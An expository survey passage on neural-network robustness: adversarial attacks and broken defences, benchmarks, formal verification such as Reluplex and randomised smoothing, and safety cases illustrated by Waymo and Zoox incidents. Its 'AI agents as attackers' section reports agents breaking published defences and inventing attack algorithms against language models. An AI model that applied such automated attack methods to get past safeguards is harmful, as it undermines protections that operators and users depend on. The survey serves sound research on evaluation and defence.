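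If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds. Nobody can do that for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks and an attack may stop at one that isn't the highest. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that some isolated higher peak might exist.

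"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its best networks scored over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack. It also found that resisting attack took a much larger network than classifying clean images did. The paper described secure neural networks as "within reach", which now looks optimistic.

### Features, not bugs

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, usually summarized as "features, not bugs". As *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes it, models are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. For example, a faint texture that people can't see might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy can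 learn to use the texture because it improves predictions, and an attacker can then add it to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

The linear account attributes the weakness to how a model adds up its inputs, and the features account to what the training data reward. They seem to me at least partly compatible, because the sum εmn describes how a large number of weak signals combine, and the features account gives a reason why a network would give weight to so many of them.

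The features account also predicts that making a network resist attack will lower its accuracy, because the network has to stop using patterns that help on ordinary images.

Later tests have cast doubt on the linear account for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network's behavior along the line from an image to its attacked version. If the account were right, the network would be nearly linear along that line. The paper found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions, and concluded that the account's basic assumption was false. The arithmetic remains exact for linear models, and the attack it inspired still works, but neither fact shows that linearity is the main cause of deep networks' vulnerability to attack.

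Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They examined the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of a given class vary in only about 10 effective dimensions, but the set that an ordinary network assigns to that class varies in about 3,060. That set nearly fills the space of possible images, so any picture of a dog is very close to an image that the network would classify as a cat.

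CLIP, which did so well under natural shifts, had the same problem. The set of images it matched strongly to a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the set for a caption of random letters was just as large. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to be more accurate under attack. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training against attacks might shrink the sets as a side effect.

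### Why published defences kept failing

Many defences proposed in these years made attacks harder to compute without making the network any more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the image enters the network. Tiny changes to a pixel then usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. The defence appears to work very well in tests, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and use that gradient to find changes large enough to remain after rounding.

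An *adaptive attack* is one designed around a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues broke eight defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020, even though several of the defenders had tried adaptive attacks themselves. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. They add that academics generally no longer regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, which is why the published attacks come in batches.

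Few of the defenders were careless, but someone who has spent a year building a defence is badly placed to think of the attack that defeats it, and has little reason to keep looking once their first few attacks fail.

AutoAttack responds to this problem by running four attacks with fixed settings, so a defender cannot choose a weak attack or tune a strong one badly. Some of the attacks use gradients, and others use only the model's outputs. The choice of attack makes a large difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network scored 51.31% under 50-step projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

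RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, uses AutoAttack to compare models under the same conditions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack almost always gave a stricter result than the original publication. The leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter, to keep out defences that merely block gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) still described AutoAttack as the test researchers widely consider most reliable.

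People can design defences to pass a fixed test. RobustBench's organisers acknowledge this weakness and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which by definition nobody can standardise. A RobustBench score is therefore good for comparing models, but less good for estimating how a model would fare against a determined expert.

### The record so far, and its price

The best-known contest on RobustBench allows an attacker to change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. In 2023 the best robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a leading score of 75.28% as of July 2026, from a model published in 2024. For ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the leader scores 62.12%.

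The best model on the leaderboard still fails on about a quarter of the images, which are small and fall into ten classes. The newest model there dates from 2024, and it is hard to tell from this whether progress has stopped or researchers have moved on to other problems.

Robustness also costs accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the best ordinary model for its task. The ImageNet leader classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, against 91.00% for the best ordinary model, which means more than twice as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Against ordinary networks of the same design, robust ImageNet models lost 8.5 points on average. (For the CIFAR sets, many of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one.)

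Whether robustness to attack is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on whether anyone is attacking the system. A hospital whose scans nobody tampers with would miss more clots and gain little, but a bank facing organised fraud might accept the lower accuracy if the robustness covers the attacks it faces.

Adversarial training may have a further drawback under distribution shift. Wang and colleagues discuss a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water, so a network can learn to judge by the background. Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on such misleading cues. But they also found conditions, such as a moderate link between cue and label, in which training with limited changes to each input reduced that reliance. Their experiments used artificial data, so it remains unclear which effect would dominate in a hospital or a car.

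Could larger models and more data close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out, using artificial images to supplement CIFAR-10. With training images of ideal quality, their fitted formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but E does not. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%. Getting to human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is a forecast for existing training methods, and a better method could change it.

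The team then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Three people tried to classify them, and their overall accuracy would be about 90% if they got all the remaining images right. The match with the predicted ceiling is striking, but it rests on only three people, all members of the research team.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or had produced what looked like a different one. Without those images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore overstates the gap between networks and people, though a large gap remains.

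### Whether small pixel changes are the right test

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that this line of research had adopted a threat model that fits few real attackers. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or take another one, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of an original. A thief who calls a bank's voice line can play any sound. Someone who tampers with a road sign cannot set pixel values directly, and opponents have beaten very strong Go programs using only legal moves. A second objection, based on Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images, is that the pixel limit does not reliably keep the correct answer unchanged, as it is meant to.

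RobustBench replies that resistance to small changes has also proved useful for other purposes, including adapting models to new tasks, interpreting them, and resisting kinds of change not seen in training. A more basic reply is that the test is deliberately easy, because the attacker must leave the picture looking almost the same and the right answer is nearly always clear. A model that fails under those limits is unlikely to resist an attacker who has more freedom.

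A low score is strong evidence against trusting a model where someone might attack it, but a high score gives little evidence of how the model would handle attacks outside the permitted set.

### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks have always needed scarce experts, which has limited how many defences anyone examines. AI agents are starting to change that. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark that gives an agent a paper on an image defence and the defence's code, then requires it to produce images that defeat the defence. They found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code from only 46 to run. Those papers yielded 51 working defences. The team added 24 more from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

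In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the conference version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real-world defences. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

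Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models, with no person involved in the search. The researchers want this kind of automated attack to become the minimum standard for testing any defence. It would also be a sensible standard for image classifiers, since a defender could run such attacks before release instead of waiting for another team to test the defence.

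As attacks become easier to mount, published robustness scores also go out of date sooner. A model that withstands this year's agents may fail against next year's, and its owner may not find out. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every input in a defined set, would still hold however good attackers became.

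## The case for mathematical guarantees

Testing reveals a failure only if someone tries an input that causes it, and a camera or radar can deliver far more inputs than anyone could try. Advocates of mathematical guarantees therefore conclude that no amount of testing is enough for a system whose mistakes can kill people. They want a certificate instead, because it covers every input in a defined set.

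Testing with attacks can also overestimate a model's robustness, so measured robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. Proofs can underestimate it, and the proven figure can only rise as better methods settle cases that earlier ones left open.

### Collision avoidance with 45 small networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally looked up each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to prove properties of these prototypes.

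Each network reads five measurements: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak turns to the left and right (1.5 degrees a second), and strong turns to the left and right (3 degrees a second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

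Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues say this is not enough for a network, which also produces an answer for every input between the tested ones.

One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not then advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with feet, radians and feet per second as the units:

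if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right),

where each s is the score of an advisory. A value of ψ near π means that the intruder points almost straight back at the aircraft.

### Splitting cases

To prove the property, the Reluplex program looks for a violation. It takes the conditions on the inputs, adds the opposite of the conclusion (that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score), and searches for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the program shows that there is none, it has proved the property.

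The difficulty comes from the networks' neurons. Each of the 300 neurons computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active and passes z on, or inactive and outputs zero. If the state of every neuron were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex method handles quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

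Reluplex avoids most of these combinations:

1. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while.
2. It adjusts the variables until they satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the neurons whose output is not max(0, z).
3. If it has had to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into a case where that neuron is active and a case where it is inactive, and searches both.
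4. Throughout, it tightens the upper and lower limits on every variable. If the limits show that z is always positive, the neuron must be active and needs no split. If a lower limit rises above an upper one, the case is impossible and the program drops it.

The fourth step saves the most work. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which the property applied, after 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total.

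For another property, the program found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. In five other cases, the program ran out of time.

### A bound worked by hand

Newer programs rely more on *bound propagation*, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and computes limits on the output. A toy network adapted from one in *Reluplex* illustrates this. Its input x ranges from −1 to 2, its two neurons are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

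The crudest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is too loose to prove the rule, even though the rule is true (y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 2). The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x = 2 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x = −1, so they can't both reach their maximums at once.

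A better method remembers that both neurons depend on x. It bounds each neuron from above by the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range:

h₁ ≤ (2x + 2)/3 and h₂ ≤ (2 − x)/3, so y ≤ (x + 4)/3.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2. That proves the rule without any splitting.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the neurons add up over many layers, and the final bound may again be too loose. The program then splits the problem, much as Reluplex does. When x ≥ 0 in the toy network, h₂ is zero and even the crude method gives y ≤ 2. When x ≤ 0, it gives y ≤ 1. A program that stops before splitting is fast, but it will fail to prove some true statements.

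### What verifiers handle now

Programs of this kind, called verifiers, compete every year on the same problems under the same time limits. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

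The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. In July 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 include the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a lack of expertise in writing verifiers may soon stop limiting progress.

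A success rate of 94% is weak evidence about networks in general, because the entrants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count. Results on image networks varied widely. The winner proved all 18 properties of a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties let only a single pixel change. It settled 123 of 200 cases for two vision transformers, a newer and more complicated design. The organisers of that test had cut these networks down to two or three layers, and the changes were at most 1/255 per colour value. For three networks that read traffic signs, the winner proved nothing and found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases. One entrant falls back on conformal prediction for larger networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

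### Randomised smoothing

Size matters much less to a method that never looks inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, that takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
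2. Run f on every noisy copy.
3. Output the class that f chose most often.
4. From the votes, work out a lower limit p_A on the probability that f chooses the winning class, and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other class.

No change to the image with an overall size ‖δ‖₂ smaller than R can then alter the answer that g gives, where

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

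The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, every noisy copy shifts by δ too, and when δ is small compared with σ the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most votes from the shift. That f has a flat boundary between classes, perpendicular to δ, and its winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 times σ, which reduces the winner's share from 90% to 50%. With any smaller shift, the winner keeps a majority whatever f is.

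Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its probability, and gave no answer if that limit was one half or less. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph and left a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. The number of copies also caps the radius R, which is just under 4σ even if all 100,000 agree.

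The guaranteed region is small. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 of the 255 brightness steps to one pixel value, or of 5 steps to each of a thousand values. If the change is spread over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, each value can move by less than half a step, whereas the attacker on the RobustBench leaderboard may move every value by 4 steps. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) surveys later work that certifies regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about the method.

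### Certified accuracy beside the empirical kind

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change to the image would alter the classification. In 2019, smoothing achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that scored 67% on ordinary images. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12%.

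Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any one colour value, and "undecided" is the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

| Test images and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
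| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The leading model on RobustBench has an empirical robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255. This is higher than the certified network's accuracy on unmodified images.

Most of that gap comes from training a network to be provable, which restricts what it can learn. Weak verifiers explain little of it, because the verifier left only 1.34% of the images undecided, so the certified network's true worst-case accuracy must lie between 35.49% and 36.83%. The wider network at 2/255 shows the trade-off between accuracy and provability, since it is more accurate on ordinary images but leaves the verifier undecided more than twice as often.

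A buyer therefore has to choose between a low accuracy figure that is guaranteed and a much higher one that a new attack could lower. I expect almost everyone to choose the higher one for an ordinary image classifier. An accuracy of 57% on ten kinds of object is too low for any high-stakes use.

### What the proof leaves out

A certificate for a photograph proves that the label stays the same under small changes to the image. It doesn't prove that the label is correct, so a model that reads scans and confidently misses a faint clot may well have a valid certificate for that mistake.

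The guarantee also applies only to inputs in the stated set, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover fog or a mattress on a motorway.

A property such as "brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead" would be better, but somebody would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "ahead and closing" as a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities over 150,528 pixel values that pick out the pictures with a pedestrian in them, and if someone could, there would be little need for a trained network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), more than a dozen verifiers support VNN-LIB, a formal language for stating properties, but users would still have to write the definition themselves. Researchers mostly prove that similar pictures get the same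 label because they can state that property formally.

Even when the inputs have clear meanings, people can specify the wrong property or one that is too weak. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, which later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The verifier correctly found the violations but could not determine whether the networks or the property needed fixing.

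The head-on property has the opposite weakness. At the speeds it specifies, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart are less than a second from meeting, so a network could satisfy the property and still warn far too late. The team left the question of whether following the advisories prevents collisions for future work. The proof also takes the measurements as given, so if the sensors report the wrong distance, it applies to a situation the aircraft is not in.

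Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, although one unfinished tool accounted for most of these errors. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this with 912 pieces of code, with known correct verdicts, for testing tools on the software as it runs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a separate program to check verifiers' proofs and proved that the checker is sound. These problems look more solvable through engineering than the problem of defining a pedestrian.

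### Proving something smaller

One reply is to leave the perception model unverified and verify a small component that comes after it. This might be the controller that turns a distance and a speed into a braking force, or a *safety filter*, which blocks any action that would break a rule. These components take a few meaningful numbers as input, as ACAS Xu does, and proofs about them can cover every state the system might be in.

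The 2026 competition included 12 cases of this kind, for control tasks with two to six measurements. The property holds if every state that the component marks as safe obeys the safety rule and the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. The best verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. In another test, the winner settled all 80 questions about whether a controller would keep a small drone stable, and proved that it would in 68 of them. Both results depend on the equations that describe how the machine moves, and in the drone test a small network replaced those equations.

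I find the case for proof strongest here, particularly for systems with a short list of actions. But a filter can act only on the perception model's output. In the Uber crash, even a fully verified braking rule would have received the same bad predictions of Elaine Herzberg's path.

Another reply keeps the camera in the proof but defines the set of inputs by changes to the scene instead of changes to pixels. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the controller, so the verifier had to consider four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Several verifiers settled all 60 cases, proving in 59 of them that the controller's output stays close to a simpler formula. This helps in analysing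 the whole system but does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

A similar test, closer to the braking problem, uses a generator that produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier checks whether a network's estimate of the distance stays within a set range. The best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples to 12. Proofs about real camera movement are also possible, but the movements are tiny. In indoor scenes, the winner proved 93 of 100 cases in which the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

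Scene-based proofs avoid having to define a pedestrian, but they require a faithful scene generator. If the generator never produces glare on a wet taxiway, the proof doesn't cover it, and the only way to find out how much the generator misses is to compare its images with real ones.

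## The case for trust within stated conditions

Broad data, attacks and proofs all leave some inputs uncovered, and safety engineers regard that as normal for any machine. They doubt that the question "Is it reliable?" has a useful general answer. They think a regulator or owner should approve a system for named conditions, watch how it performs there, widen the conditions as evidence builds up, and withdraw approval when it fails. A driving system might first be approved for dry city streets in daylight with a person at the wheel, and later for night, rain and freeways.

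This approach requires less of the technology than a proof does. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixel values, because the evidence comes from how the whole system, including its sensors and the people who help it, performs in its real setting. But it depends heavily on the people in charge, who have to choose the conditions well, notice failures, and withdraw permission even when someone is profiting from it.

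### Operating conditions and safety cases

Operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances for which a system is approved. Engineers who work on automated driving call them the operational design domain, and a usable description covers roads, speeds, weather, light and the boundaries of the service area. For an AI system that reads medical scans, the description would list the scanner models, the type of examination and the patients' ages, and the product's instructions would need to include these limits so that the hospital knows them. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only within specific areas or conditions.

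A limit helps only if someone or something can tell when the system has crossed it. On 20 June 2026, a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones around it. Barmann (2026) reports in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* that the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out after an employee guided it remotely. Zoox recalled its whole fleet because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke. A rule against driving into smoke would not have stopped a car that could not detect it. US regulators have investigated a related weakness in Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility.

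A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose the main claim is that a car will not endanger workers in freeway construction zones. The developer might support it with three smaller claims: that the car recognises cones and closure signs in time, that it slows down when unsure, and that staff load planned closures into its maps. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests, simulations or logged miles. A reviewer can then focus on the weakest claim. For example, if the maps miss emergency closures, the argument is incomplete even if the cars have driven many miles.

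UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should address. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers should address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken in service that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the construction-zone claim, one indicator could be the number of closures that cars enter for every thousand they pass.

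ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design can't cope with some situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can remove a known hazard by improving the system or by excluding the situation from the operating conditions. To find unknown hazards, they have to search for conditions that trigger a failure, such as low sun behind a traffic light. They then have to argue, partly from statistics, that few unknown hazards remain.

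### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence makes this probability equal to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it did no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

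That seemed impractical in 2016 but no longer does. Waymo's 4,488 cars would cover the distance in a little over three months at the same impossible pace, or in a few years at a realistic one. But a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, takes about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on nearly a hundred deaths. Researchers therefore mostly compare more common events, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

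The rule also assumes that future trials resemble past ones. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a failure, but only one mile in 10,000 was in a construction zone. Those 10,000 construction-zone miles rule out only failure rates above about one per 3,300 miles there. On a new type of road, n starts at zero, so the rule sets no limit on the failure rate. City driving gives some reason to expect competence on freeways, but the formula doesn't account for it.

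A software update weakens the inference in another way. Let d be the share of miles on which the new release acts differently from the old one. Then

p_new ≤ p_old + d.

If a new release behaves differently from the old one on one mile in 100,000 of replayed drives, the old release's record alone shows only that the new failure rate is no higher than about one in 100,000 miles. That limit is nearly a thousand times the death rate for human driving. Most of the differences will be harmless or improvements, but only tests of the new release can show that.

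Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows that a driving record can be accurate evidence about one software release but not the next. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing with NHTSA, the feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes treated themselves as blocking it and drove on. The first known case came on 22 September, soon after the release went to most of the fleet.

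Trials may not be independent either. A fleet running one program can make the same mistake many times in a night at a badly marked closure, where two human drivers might make different mistakes or none. The fleet's millions of miles may therefore contain far fewer independent trials than the total suggests. A clean record is also weak evidence of how a system would perform against an opponent.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

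Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted the crashes that Waymo must report to federal regulators, through January 2025, and divided the total by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They calculated the human rate from crash records for similar vehicles on similar types of road in the same places, and compared the two rates for 11 types of crash.

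Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types increased significantly.

All the researchers worked for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. The human figures also need adjusting for minor crashes that aren't reported to the police, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. Neither problem seems big enough to explain differences this large, particularly for airbag crashes, which are harder to miss. The average human driver also has an older car with fewer safety features, but a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, took this into account. Waymo's injury claims were 92%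 lower than those for human drivers generally, and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models.

The comparison provides little evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would bring 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a better than even chance of having none. The comparison also pools many software releases and covers ordinary streets; Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, ten months after the data end.

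Within those limits, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did on similar streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports more recent company figures of a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with injuries.

### Freeway permission, withdrawn and restored

Waymo's move onto freeways tested the other half of the approach, widening the operating conditions. A company spokesperson said the cars had driven on California highways for years before the public rides began (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The following sequence for 2026 comes from the recall filings at NHTSA and Rivers's account of the later filings.

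| Date | What happened | Effect on freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricts it until it has improved how cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricts it again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on the recalled cars | It begins again from 25 June |
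| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | None until November |
| 9 November | Three more events in closed lanes | California bans it on 11 November, and Waymo then halts it nationwide |

Five of the April events happened on one day and all seven May events on another, as one would expect when cars running identical software meet the same closure. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

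The autumn events show that this did not solve the problem, but not whether it helped, because neither count comes with the number of closures the cars passed correctly. A fleet that doubled its freeway driving could have more incidents but a lower incident rate.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, acted without waiting for an incident rate. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. (Potter dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November, but Rivers' summary of the recall documents lists three closed-lane events on 9 November.) A department spokesperson told KQED, for *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the repeated entries into areas where people were working posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and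 came after the earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

The DMV's order of 11 November covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Testing continues with a trained specialist in the car. Before the ban ends, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

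To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without an entry, all on the same software. A company of its size could do this, though slowly if every car needs a specialist on board. Simulation could supply far more closures, provided they include whatever confused the cars on Route 101.

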